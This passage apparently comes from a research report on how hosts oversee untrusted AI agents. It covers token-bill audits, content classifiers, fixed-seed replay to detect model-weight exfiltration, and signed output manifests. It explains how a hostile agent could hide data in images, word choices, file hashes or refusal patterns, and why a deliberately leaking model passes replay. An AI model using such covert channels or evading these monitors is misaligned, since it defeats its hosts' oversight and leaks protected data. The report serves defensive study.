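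*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate such a bill. A provider can report tokens that the model never produced, or pad the reasoning with low-effort text. A perfect counter would catch only the false reports, because the model does generate the padding and the count is therefore correct. For agents, the equivalent is *call inflation*, where the service makes or reports more calls to models and tools than the task needs.

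### Checking a provider's token count

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* uses the question and the answer to estimate how long the hidden reasoning should have been. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider commit to its hidden reasoning and an outside auditor check parts of it. It reported catching up to 94.7 per cent of inflated token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an auditor access to the model and reported that about 70 queries were enough to expose a dishonest provider.

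Hoque and colleagues later defeated these three methods, so the reported success rates apply to providers that do not adapt their cheating to the audit.

Hoque and colleagues suggest a small TEE that counts the tokens and signs a receipt. Because the TEE counts the actual tokens, a provider couldn't misreport how visible text was divided into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the receipt must also cover running the model, because otherwise a provider could feed the TEE padding that the model never produced and get a valid receipt for it.

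*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ties the count to the model without a TEE by requiring cryptographic proofs for a few randomly chosen requests. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for the proofs only after the answers arrive. If a provider cheats on a share *α* of requests and the auditor detects each false answer with probability *d*, the provider's chance of escaping *N* checks is (1 − *αd*)^*N*. With *α* at 10 per cent and *d* at 1 per cent, about 3,000 checks reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

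Producing 3,000 proofs a day would be a small load for a large service, and the prototype's output slowed by less than 1 per cent. But Guo and colleagues assume an honest auditor and a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of requests. By the same formula, catching a provider that cheats on 1 per cent would take about 30,000 checks. The method is also better at deterring a large company from cheating routinely than at settling one customer's bill.

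### Receipts for a whole agent job

An agent may call models hundreds of times, often through a *broker*, a company that passes each call to one of several providers. Even if each receipt is genuine, the broker can charge for one call twice and leave out another. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes TokenProv, which checks the whole bill.

The customer signs a policy that limits the tokens, attempts, retries and money the job may use. Whenever a call passes from the harness to the broker, or from the broker to a provider, both sides sign a record of it. At the end, an auditor matches every call that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. The auditor can detect a missing receipt if the provider kept its signed record and sends it directly to the auditor.

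The provider backs each receipt with a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a cryptographic proof. Proofs are slow to produce, so the provider can commit to the data immediately and produce the proof only if an auditor asks for it. In a test with eight calls, this cut the delay during the job from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. The auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills it was given, although each carried valid signatures.

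The tests do not yet show a complete trusted count. The proofs covered the arithmetic of the charges and their link to the request, but not the model run itself. The TEE test covered only the signing of receipts, while the accounting ran on the ordinary machine. TokenProv accepted every false bill in a test where the harness, broker and provider agreed on a consistent false account. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, a correct bill can still include calls that the job did not need.

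The film job is simpler in one way, because it involves no broker or outside provider. But the group, which supplies the model, would gain from reporting too few tokens rather than too many. The two sides could agree on a small program that passes every request to the model and counts the tokens, including reasoning tokens. They would run this program in the confidential virtual machine, sandbox the agent so that it cannot alter or bypass the counter, and use attestation to confirm the arrangement.

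That would give them a token count they could both accept, but the count would not measure the GPU's work. A token takes more computation to process after a long input than after a short one, and the agent may also use the GPU to decode video, which produces no tokens. For that work they would still have to agree on a fixed price or trust the archive's clock.

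## Inspecting outbound text, images, audio and files

When the film agent finishes, its output folder holds a report, 400 stills and 12 clips. The archive has three questions to ask about them:

- *Is any of the content forbidden?* A still might show a person who never agreed to appear.
- *Does it contain data that the archive wants to keep?* A clip might include a scene that is not for release.
- *Does it carry a hidden message?* The agent might have encoded other footage in the pixels of a harmless still, or in the report's choice of words.

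A person or a program can inspect the files for forbidden content and protected data, and researchers have measured how often such checks fail. No inspector can rule out every hidden message, but the archive can limit how much information one could contain.

### Matching against known material

The simplest check compares each outgoing file with a list of forbidden ones. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, but a *perceptual hash* changes little when the picture changes little. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of training images, gives the steps of a common version:

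1. Convert the image to shades of grey and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Break it down mathematically into patterns, from broad to fine.
3. Keep the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
4. Write a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Two images match if their 64-bit hashes differ by only a few bits. The hash tolerates mild compression, resizing and small overlays, but it is sensitive to flips, crops and colour shifts. Different pictures with the same broad layout can also match. In *MONET*, the hashes of unrelated photographs of small objects on plain backgrounds differed by a single bit.

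Online services use this kind of matching to find known images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collected their error figures. Google's reviewers did not confirm 18 of 1,576 matches in 2023 (1.14 per cent) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (0.54 per cent). Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, has a false-positive rate estimated from testing at no more than 1 in 50 billion. These figures are not comparable, because Google's is the share of matches that were wrong, while a false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless items that are wrongly matched.

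*CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on a system for analysing child abuse investigations, points out that hash matching cannot detect new material that nobody has hashed. The film archive could hash every picture it knows to be forbidden, but matching would still be of limited use because most of the agent's stills will be frames that nobody has reviewed before.

### Classifiers for new material

A *classifier* is a model that sorts items into categories, including items it has never seen. Some now handle several media. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for text, images, video and audio.

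*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as classifiers of harmful content. The table gives averages over the models that accept each medium.

| Medium | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 86% | 10% |
| Images | 89% | 17% |
| Audio | 90% | 12% |
| Video | 42% | 15% |

The best model overall, MiMo-V2.5, wrongly flagged only 1 or 2 per cent of harmless items but missed 35 per cent of the harmful videos. Another model, MultiGuard, caught 98 per cent of those videos but also flagged 55 per cent of blank ones, so its high detection rate is weak evidence that it was responding to the videos' content. A host should therefore ask for both the false-positive rate and the miss rate before buying a classifier.

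Some content is harmful only in combination. On average, the models caught 39 per cent of cases in which a harmless sentence and a harmless picture had a harmful meaning together. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with three AI judges that assessed generated videos with sound. The judges missed harm that the sound and picture conveyed jointly, and they agreed unanimously on only 62 per cent of the videos. Three human experts agreed on 96 per cent. The archive has only 12 clips to check, so somebody should watch them with the sound on.

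Wang and colleagues tested requests that people might send to an AI system, so error rates for outgoing files could differ. Their categories, such as violence and fraud, also omit the archive's main concern, which is whether the people in a film consented to appear. A general classifier cannot determine this, so the archive would have to supply that information itself.

### Why most alarms can be false

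Suppose a host inspects 10,000 items, of which 10 are forbidden. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of forbidden items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The classifier will raise 9 or 10 true alarms (10 × 0.95 = 9.5) and about 100 false ones (9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9), so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are right. If its misses are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one forbidden item gets through.

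The classifier is still useful because staff can review about 110 items instead of 10,000. But if the host automatically refused every flagged item, it would refuse more than ten harmless items for each forbidden one.

The result depends heavily on how common forbidden items are. If 12 of the agent's 400 stills are forbidden, the same classifier raises about 11 true alarms and 4 false ones. But Microsoft identified only 0.00027 per cent of the items it processed in 2024 as child sexual abuse material, or fewer than three in a million. In a million such items, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most three true ones.

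This is often hard to see from published accuracy figures. The European Commission repeats a claim by Thorn, a maker of detection tools, that its classifier can reach 99 per cent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Both figures can be true only if at least 9 per cent of the items scanned are forbidden, a far higher share than on a large messaging service.

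### Searching for the host's own data

The archive has to search the stills from the film job for particular scenes it has decided to withhold. Matching the archive's footage is not in itself a reason to refuse a still, because every still in the job is a copy of that footage.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tests ways of recognising copies after cropping, compression and other changes. When each method was set to allow one false match in 10 million comparisons, the best found 75.5 per cent of the altered images. Even at that rate, false matches add up, because the archive has to compare every still with every protected frame. Checking 400 stills would produce about 4 false matches if there were 100,000 protected frames, and about 400 if there were 10 million.

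In a search for copies, a match is much better evidence than the lack of one. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of medical scans, had people check 5,000 pairs that a search had proposed as the closest matches. Of the pairs the search flagged as copies, 99 per cent were copies, but so were about a quarter of the pairs it had not flagged.

Scanned documents are harder still, because two scans of the same page can differ enough to have different perceptual hashes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) therefore describes a two-stage search, in which a quick search picks the ten most similar documents and a slower program compares small details in each pair. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried a second stage that checked whether details lined up in both images, but found no improvement in detection for the same rate of false matches.

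A program can search the written report for names, addresses and telephone numbers from the archive's records, but it finds exact wording more easily than meaning. If the report mentions "the mayor's younger brother" in reel 212, a search for names would miss the phrase even though it identifies him.

### Strict formats and re-encoding

The archive can also reduce what it has to inspect by accepting only a table instead of a free-form report. Each row would give a reel number, a start time and one of 20 scene types. A program can check every field, and no field has room for a remark about the mayor's brother. The agent could still encode about 2,900 bits in the order of 400 rows, so the archive should sort them by reel and time. The group would lose the agent's explanations, which may be a large part of what it wanted.

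The archive could then cut the stills and clips itself. The agent would supply only the reel numbers and times, and the archive's software would copy those frames from the original footage. The agent could no longer hide anything in the pixels, but it could still convey something by its choice of frame. A ten-second scene at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, so choosing one can convey up to 7.9 bits. Over 400 stills that comes to about 395 bytes, compared with the 3 MB that an agent could hide in 1 per cent of its 300 MB allowance. If the archive always takes the middle frame of the scene, the agent loses this choice too, though it still chooses which scenes to report.

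If the agent has to produce the images itself, the archive can *re-encode* them (decode each file and save it again in a standard format). This removes hidden comments, unused parts of the file and many small changes to the pixels, but it can leave invisible watermarks, which are designed to survive ordinary processing. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, a 256-bit image watermark kept 98.8 per cent of its bits after JPEG compression, and other watermarks survived MP3 and H.264, the usual formats for sound and video. With one 256-bit watermark in each, 400 stills could carry 12.8 kB through re-encoding.

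*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes similar treatment for a data centre's network traffic. Its gateway includes an *active warden*, a device that rewrites any field the sender could fill freely. The warden sets padding to zero, replaces certain numbers in the packet headers with random ones and sends packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carries less information.

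Failures can carry information too. If a sender can choose where a response of up to 8,000 tokens breaks off, one apparent crash conveys about 13 bits. The film archive avoids most of these problems by releasing the whole folder at once, at a time it chooses.

### Why no inspector can find every hidden message

The case against a perfect inspector goes as follows:

1. Most jobs have many acceptable outputs. The report could call something a "stall" or a "stand", and nobody would object.
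2. The sender and the reader can share a secret key that gives such choices a meaning.
3. With good encryption, the message looks like a series of random choices to anyone without the key.
4. An honest model also makes random choices, because its software picks words partly by chance.
5. An inspector without the key therefore cannot tell the two apart, and a rule strict enough to reject the hidden messages would reject honest outputs about as often.

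*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2002 theorem on the limits of detecting hidden messages. If secure encryption exists, then for any inspector that works in a reasonable time and wrongly flags a share *α* of honest outputs, there is a way to hide messages that the inspector catches with a probability of at most *α* + *δ*, where *δ* is tiny. An inspector that flags 1 per cent of honest outputs would therefore catch at most slightly more than 1 per cent of messages hidden this way.

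The theorem doesn't mean every agent can do this. The method it relies on may take far too long to run, and a careless sender may use a method that an inspector recognises. Even so, the archive cannot treat a clean inspection as proof that a file contains no message.

The best reply is to limit the size of the hidden message. If an honest output is equally likely to be any of eight sentences, choosing one of them conveys at most three bits, whatever key the reader holds. More generally, an output cannot reliably hide more information than its *entropy*, which measures in bits how unpredictable it is. The strict table therefore helps even though the archive never finds a message. For ordinary text, the host needs another way to make the output predictable.

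### Replaying the model with the same seed

*Fixed-seed replay* checks a language model's output by repeating the run and measuring how far the output departs from the expected one. Much of the unpredictability in a model's output is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using numbers that look random but are calculated from a starting value, the *seed*. Anyone who runs the same model on the same input with the same seed should therefore get the same tokens.

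Two honest runs can still differ slightly. GPUs round their results, and they may add the same numbers in a different order when handling more requests at once. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a replay system for a company whose server an intruder has taken over. The intruder wants to send out the company's model weights inside ordinary answers to users. The defence has these steps:

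1. A gateway records every input, output and seed, along with the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of these records and loads a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each position in an answer, this server works out which token the seed should have produced, given the text that actually came before it. If it wrote its own answer instead, one harmless difference could change everything that followed.
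4. It scores each token by how plausibly rounding could explain it, and notes how highly the model ranked it.
5. Security staff investigate answers with large unexplained differences.

The server can check a whole answer in one pass, and models typically process text this way 3 to 10 times faster than they generate it token by token.

To find out how much information a message could still carry, Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that the check would accept at each position. A position carries no information if the check accepts only one token, and at most one bit if it accepts two. In their tests on four open models, rounding left the next token undecided at only about 2 per cent of positions.

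For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the remaining capacity was less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Copying out a 1 TB model might take over 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 per cent in their abstract and as 0.01 per cent in the body of the paper.

### How much 0.1 bits per token is

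Cankaya and colleagues used this result to estimate about 0.1 hidden bits per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 151,936 possible tokens, so a completely free choice of token carries log₂(151,936), or about 17.2 bits. Half a per cent of that is 0.086 bits, which they rounded up. At 0.1 bits each, one million tokens could carry 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, compared with 10.8 kilobytes without the rounding.

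That is about 2,000 words of plain text, which is plenty for a password or a list of names but too little for stolen footage, since a single 300 kB still is 24 times as large. The amount that can be leaked also grows with the amount of text. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second at this rate, enough to copy a 1 TB model in under three days.

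The 200-fold slowdown also somewhat overstates the benefit of replay. It assumes that, without replay, an intruder could send any token at any position. Such output would be gibberish, and a filter that measures how surprising a text is would probably flag it at once. Text that has to read naturally carries far less than 17 bits per token even without replay, so the improvement over simpler checks is less than 200-fold.

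### Adding up weak evidence

A sender who spreads a hidden message over many answers may leave too little evidence in any one of them to justify an alarm. But a monitor that raises an alarm at the first very odd token will eventually flag an honest server. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token, 50,000 tokens from an honest server would produce about five false alarms.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) offers a way around this with a test that combines evidence from whole answers in a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor raises the score if it finds a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause, and otherwise lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. It triggers an alarm when the score reaches 200.

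Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers contain such a mismatch. At the strongest setting the test allows, each answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and each answer without one halves it. For an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the average score stays at 1. By a theorem from 1939, the chance that an honest server's score reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Four answers in a row with a mismatch would take the score from 1 to 915.

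The actual test averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different sizes, and adjusts the multipliers as it goes. It allows another 0.5 per cent for errors in measuring how honest servers behave, which brings the limit on false alarms to 1 per cent.

The test detected every simulated series of answers from a sender that did not know the seed, on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It never flagged an honest server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the token classification from Rinberg and colleagues, with an alarm at the first token in its most suspicious class. That alarm went off for nearly every honest series and missed every sender without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence over time, so this result is evidence against the simple alarm but not against their limit on capacity.

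Results differed between models when the sender knew the seed and could imitate ordinary rounding differences. On Qwen3-32B, the test always detected a message of 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected one of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, a million tokens would carry 3.8 kilobytes. Noise makes a message harder to detect, and honest replay was much noisier on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where 1.65 per cent of tokens differed, compared with 0.55 per cent on Qwen3-32B.

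### What replay requires of the host

A host that wants to use replay needs several things:

- the exact model, code and settings that produced the output
- a complete record of inputs, outputs and seeds that the workload cannot alter
- seeds that the workload cannot choose and, ideally, cannot see
- the same kind of hardware and software for both runs, and a sample of honest runs to show how much they normally differ
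- a trusted machine for the second run

If the host checks only a sample of outputs, the workload must not be able to predict which ones the host will pick. When 1 per cent of outputs carry messages, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, though the host must still be able to recognise it.

More reproducible computation would help, because if a replay has to match the original output exactly, there is almost no room to hide a message in the choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that gives identical results every time, including some that the AI company DeepSeek has released for its own large models.

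When the seed is unavailable, the host can compare a compact summary of the model's internal calculations, as *DiFR* (2025) describes. The comparison is very sensitive to changes in the model, but it does not verify that the software picked each token fairly, so it is a poor substitute when the concern is a hidden message.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because their input includes whatever their tools return. If the host repeats a run a day later, a web page the agent looked up may have changed, and every later step may change with it. The host therefore has to record each tool result and supply it during the replay. It also has to record the clock times the agent read and the order in which parallel tools finished.

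Even with a perfect recording, the statistical guarantee against false alarms depends on the inputs resembling those on which the host measured honest behaviour. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail when someone chooses prompts in response to earlier results, which an agent does at every step. The film job is one of the easier cases because its footage never changes and it has no network connection.

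But the film job has a more serious problem because the group supplied the model. Replay shows whether an output came from the stated model and prompt, and Rinberg and colleagues say it offers no defence when the model is intended to leak. If the group had trained its model to hide footage in the report, a replay would produce the same report with the same footage hidden in it, and the archive would find no mismatch.

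Replay would protect the archive better if the archive chose a model it trusted and could read the prompts. As long as the group brings its own secret model, the archive gets more protection from accepting only a sorted table and cutting the stills itself.

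## How a host holds, releases or refuses results

After inspecting the film agent's 413 files (the report, 400 stills and 12 clips), the archive has to decide which to release. If it refuses 12 stills that show a person who never agreed to appear and releases the other 401 files, the group will want evidence that it refused those stills for a proper reason and left the other files as the agent made them.

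### What counts as a veto

A host's veto applies to both held outputs and requested actions. Hosts also have four other powers that can look similar:

- *Stopping a job* ends the agent's work but does not settle what happens to the files it has already written.
- *Editing* an output, for example by blurring a face, gives the group a file that its agent did not produce.
- *Delaying* a release keeps the file in the hold without a decision. An endless delay has the same effect as a refusal, but gives the group no decision to appeal against.
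- *Revoking* a release works only while the host still controls access to the file. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* describes a health research platform that shows released results only to approved people until publication. It could close that access again, but it could not recall a copy that someone had already made.

If the archive wrongly refuses a still, it can release it the following week, but many actions with outside effects cannot be undone. If the film agent had a network connection and tried to order a $400 scan of a damaged reel from a laboratory, the archive would have to approve or refuse the order before it went out. The agent might spend some of its two hours waiting for that decision.

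### From production to appeal

A file in the film job could go through these states:

1. *Produced.* The agent finishes the file and can no longer change it.
2. *Listed.* A program adds the file's hash to the output manifest and signs the completed list. The group receives a copy.
3. *Held.* The file waits for inspection.
4. *Inspected.* Staff and programs check it. If a program crashes, the file stays in the hold.
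5. *Released or refused.* The archive signs its decision and gives a reason for any refusal.
6. *Appealed.* The group can ask a different reviewer to look at a refused file.

Ball (2025), in *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy*, sets out similar steps for an NHS data environment in north-east England. A researcher puts a file in an export folder and emails a form. A reviewer approves the file, rejects it or sends it back for changes, and logs the reason. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to another reviewer. The policy has no signed manifest and probably has less need for one, because researchers work inside the environment and see their results before they ask to export them, whereas the research group never sees the agent's output folder.

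### What the manifest proves about 413 files

The group can compare what it receives with the manifest:

| What the group finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| A listed file with a matching hash | Nobody has altered the file |
| A listed file with a different hash | Somebody altered or damaged the file |
| A listed file replaced by a signed refusal | The archive refused it |
| A listed file with neither a delivery nor a refusal | The archive lost it or withheld it without saying so |
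| A file that is not on the list | Somebody added it later |

In the example, the group should find 401 matching files and 12 signed refusals. If it has only 11 refusals, it can ask about the specific file that is missing.

All this depends on who signs the list. If the archive makes and signs the list alone, it can leave out the 12 stills and present a seemingly complete record of 401 files. If the agent signs on an ordinary machine, the archive can read the agent's signing key from memory. A TEE would protect the key, but a hostile agent could still list files that it never produced and let the group accuse the archive of losing them.

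The signer should therefore be a small program that both sides have inspected, running inside the TEE but outside the agent's control. It creates its own key, and attestation shows the group that the key belongs to this program. It hashes each file itself as it passes the file to the hold. The archive then checks the files against the list and adds its own signature, so it cannot later claim that a file never arrived.

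The manifest is also outbound media, and it leaves before anyone has inspected the files. With 32-byte hashes, 413 entries take about 13 kB. An agent could make tiny changes to a still until its hash began with the bits it wanted to send, and about 1,000 attempts would let it set roughly 10 bits. The group could also check guesses about a refused file against its hash, which would be easy if the file contained only "yes" or "no". To prevent both, the signing program can add a secret random number to each file before hashing it, and reveal that number only when the archive releases the file.

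Re-encoding stills to remove hidden data changes their hashes, so if the archive wants this done, an agreed program has to re-encode them before the signer makes the list. If the archive wants to blur a face after that, it should refuse the original and send the blurred copy as a separate, labelled file.

A full archive of exports would be better evidence than hashes because it preserves the contents. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a system that stores a copy of every file entering or leaving, along with the approval records. But the operator holds those copies, so they settle a dispute only for people who trust the operator.

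### How secure research environments check outputs

Secure research environments have the most experience of holding results. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs one with 868 active projects. It follows the Five Safes framework, under which trained researchers (safe people) work on approved projects (safe projects) in a secure setting (safe settings), using data that staff have stripped of identifying details (safe data). Staff check the results before releasing them (safe outputs).

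The film archive can approve the project and secure the setting, but the agent has no professional accreditation to lose, and the footage shows recognisable faces. The archive therefore depends more on its final check than ONS does.

For statistics, checkers use several standard tests. The simplest is a minimum count. Ball's policy suppresses any count under 10, because a small group may reveal something about each member. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), describes others, such as a dominance rule, which might require the two largest contributors to make up less than 80 per cent of a total. If two cinemas earned £980,000 of a town's £1 million in ticket sales, either could subtract its own sales from the total and closely estimate the other's. For a simple regression, the number of observations usually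 has to exceed the number of fitted coefficients by at least 10, so that nobody can present the data itself as a model.

Two tables that are each safe to release alone can be unsafe together. If one shows that 25 people in a village have an illness and another shows that 24 of them are under 90, a neighbour may be able to identify the one patient aged 90 or over. Checkers call this *differencing*, and Ball's reviewers look for it by comparing each request with earlier releases.

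Some environments apply such rules without exception. Preen and colleagues prefer to treat them as starting points, because good fixed rules are hard to write. For example, a zero in a table can reveal that nobody in a region earned above a certain amount, but a zero for cancer of an organ among people born without it reveals nothing. Researchers who want an exception must show that the output is safe, that it matters and that their case is unusual, and the checker then makes the final decision.

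### How long checking takes

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that OpenSAFELY received 447 requests from July 2021 to October 2022, with a median of five files each. It answered 49 per cent within two days and 91 per cent within seven, although an answer could be a request for changes. Reviewers timed 75 reviews, of which about 55 per cent took under 10 minutes and about 95 per cent took under 30, so most of a researcher's wait was time in a queue.

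Other services have been slower or rationed requests. During a busy period, ONS asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days. Ball's policy promises standard reviews within five working days, but lets reviewers put off any files beyond five a week from the same workspace. At five files a week, the film job's 413 files would take 83 weeks to review.

Researchers can shorten the wait by preparing their outputs well. *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service, requires them to apply disclosure controls before submitting, because poorly prepared files take staff time away from other projects.

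SACRO's tools help with this preparation. A researcher adds a short prefix to an ordinary command for making a table, and the software makes the table, tests it and marks it as a pass, a fail or a case for review. A pass means only that the table met minimum standards, and the software does not check for differencing between tables. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, reports that a Scottish environment tried the tools on past projects and found them as accurate as a human checker, but it gives no error rates.

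ONS, where two people independently check every output, has run a larger trial. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reported early problems with the versions for Stata and R, two common statistics programs. A later DARE UK summary, *SOAR*, describes a 14-month project but gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

*ReLEAF* (2026) comes closer to the film job because researchers using it send code to the organisation that holds the data. Each request may contain one Python function, run for up to 10 minutes and return up to 10 MB. An early version required an AI model to review every request. Partly because these reviews were opaque, the designers replaced them with an optional chatbot that can explain its judgements and help fix the code.

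### Data hidden in ordinary results

Checkers have caught patient records in files that seemed to contain only results. Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, recreated three such cases with invented data:

- A file of performance figures for an AI model also contained the table of patients used to train it, because the researcher had saved everything together in Python's "pickle" format.
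- A support vector machine, a classifier that stores some of its training examples, contained patients' rescaled measurements. The researcher had also asked to export the statistics needed to reverse the rescaling.
- A web page of results had a spreadsheet embedded in it as encoded text.

An unusually large file sometimes prompted a closer look, but the classifier was small. Baragilly and colleagues advise hosts to ban pickle-style files where possible and prefer plain text. The film archive cannot turn its stills into plain text, so re-encoding them is the nearest equivalent.

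### Releasing a trained model

If the group's model keeps learning as it watches the footage and the group wants the updated weights back, the weights would also be an output, and nobody can check them by reading them. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the environments it studied had no mature process for this. Ball's policy still forbids the release of trained models and free-text summaries, so it would also block the film agent's report.

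Other environments attack a model to test it before release. In a *membership inference attack*, the tester tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that combines several attacks with rules for riskier types of model. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes such tests at a secure environment in Dundee, where an expert with full access to the model measures how well various attacks recover its training data. The staff judge the model by the worst result, and HIC reserves the right to refuse release even after these tests.

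Smith and colleagues found that the risk of disclosure was only weakly related to accuracy in models built from decision trees. A host may therefore be able to insist on a safer version without making the model much less useful. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning for release from the start of a project. It assigns 28 recommendations to particular roles and grades projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do.

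A failed attack is limited evidence of safety, because someone may later find a better attack. If the group does not need the updated weights, the archive should delete them.

### Tracekit Box

Research environments mostly review finished results. If an agent has a network connection, the host also has to make decisions while the agent works, and *Tracekit Box* shows one way to make and record them. It is mainly for coding agents and does not support GPUs, so the film agent could not run in it.

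The agent's microVM has no network card, so the agent can reach the outside only through a few channels that the host controls. A separate program, the *signer*, decides whether the host may start a command in the microVM, open a connection or copy a changed file into the real project, and it signs each decision. The agent cannot reach the signer.

Suppose a coding agent tries to download a file from a website that is not on its allowlist. The signer checks the request first. If the signer allows it, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it, and fails if nobody answers. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a list of edits. The signer decides on every file before the host writes any of them, and files that control automated jobs need extra consent.

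If the signer stops responding, nothing more can run or connect. If the system loses an important record, it stops the job and notes the gap. At the end, it exports the signed record in a form anyone can check offline.

The system passed all 13 end-to-end tests in 28.5 seconds. Automated tests with malformed input exposed nine flaws, which the developer fixed. The worst one could have sent a password to the wrong website while the record named only the approved one. In a demonstration, the record contained 46 decisions, covering seven commands and 39 connections.

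These tests followed scripts, and nobody has yet told a capable agent to try to escape. Tracekit Box controls which websites an agent can contact but not what it sends to approved ones. If writing fails partway, the system reports which files it changed but does not restore them.

The research group would have a more basic objection, because the signer runs on the host's machine. The signed record therefore protects an origin from its host much less than it protects a host from its agent. In the published tests, the signer ran under the same user account as the main program, so another program under that account could have forged records. A witness on a second machine can detect later changes to the record, but it cannot verify that an entry was true when it was signed.

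### Actions whose outcome is unknown

An approved action can also go wrong after it leaves the host. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes rules for this situation, called the Host Governance Contract, which are meant to keep an organisation's decisions in force even when it switches to another company's agent.

The order for the $400 scan shows how the rules work:

1. The agent proposes an order with a particular laboratory, reel, price and delivery address. An archivist approves it. If the agent then changes the address, the approval no longer applies.
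2. The approval creates a *dispatch right*, which allows the host to send that order at most once.
3. Just before sending the order, the host checks again that the agent still has permission. It marks the right as used, in storage that survives a crash, and then sends the order.
4. The connection fails before the laboratory replies. The order may or may not have arrived, so the host records the outcome as unknown and does not send it again.
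5. The host blocks any action that could duplicate the order or depend on it, even if a replacement agent proposes it under a new name.
6. An archivist asks the laboratory, finds the order and records the evidence. The host can then lift the block.

The host has to mark the right as used before it sends the order. If it sent the order first and crashed before marking the right, it would restart with an unused right and might order a second $400 scan. With the right marked first, a crash can still leave the order unsent, and a person then has to find that out. Majid accepts that risk to avoid repeating an action.

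By default, the block covers every controlled action in the job, including reading protected data, so one lost reply from a laboratory could stop the film agent from opening more reels. The host can narrow the block if it has reliable rules about which actions affect each other, or an authorised person can make a recorded exception.

The contract cannot ensure that the laboratory processes an order only once, and cancelling the job does not cancel an order already sent. Majid proposes 13 tests but reports no working system or measurements. The safety arguments depend on the agent having no other route to the outside and on the host's records being accurate. Like Tracekit Box, the contract therefore gives the origin little protection from a dishonest host.

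### When a refusal gives something away

Even if the archive accepts only strictly formatted files, which leave the agent almost no room for a hidden message, a hostile agent could send one through the refusals. To send a 1, it includes a still that it knows the archive will refuse, and to send a 0, it includes a harmless one. Each item then carries up to one bit, so 413 items could carry 413 bits, or about 52 bytes, which is enough for a name and a date. If the archive also picks one of eight reasons for each refusal, each item has nine possible outcomes and the limit rises to about 164 bytes.

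Honest agents can cause smaller leaks. If the archive refuses to release a still because someone in it did not consent, the group learns that the scene includes such a person.

Reporting only the number of refusals does not help if the group can recognise which stills are missing. Releasing either the whole batch or nothing would cut the leak to one bit, but the group would lose the other 412 files if one still was bad. For most jobs, broad categories of reason and a limit on resubmissions seem a better compromise. Without that limit, the agent could get another 413 bits from every new batch.

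### When a partial release misleads

Removing a few items can make the rest misleading. If the 12 refused stills were the only ones from 1947, the group might conclude that the archive has no footage of markets from that year.

If a checker removes a small count from a table but leaves the total, a reader can work out the missing number. In a table with counts of 120, 80 and 6 and a total of 206, for example, removing only the 6 doesn't hide it. SACRO's tools can recalculate the total as 200, which protects the small group, but the table no longer counts everyone. A note saying that the table omits small groups keeps readers from taking 200 as the full count, without revealing the missing number.

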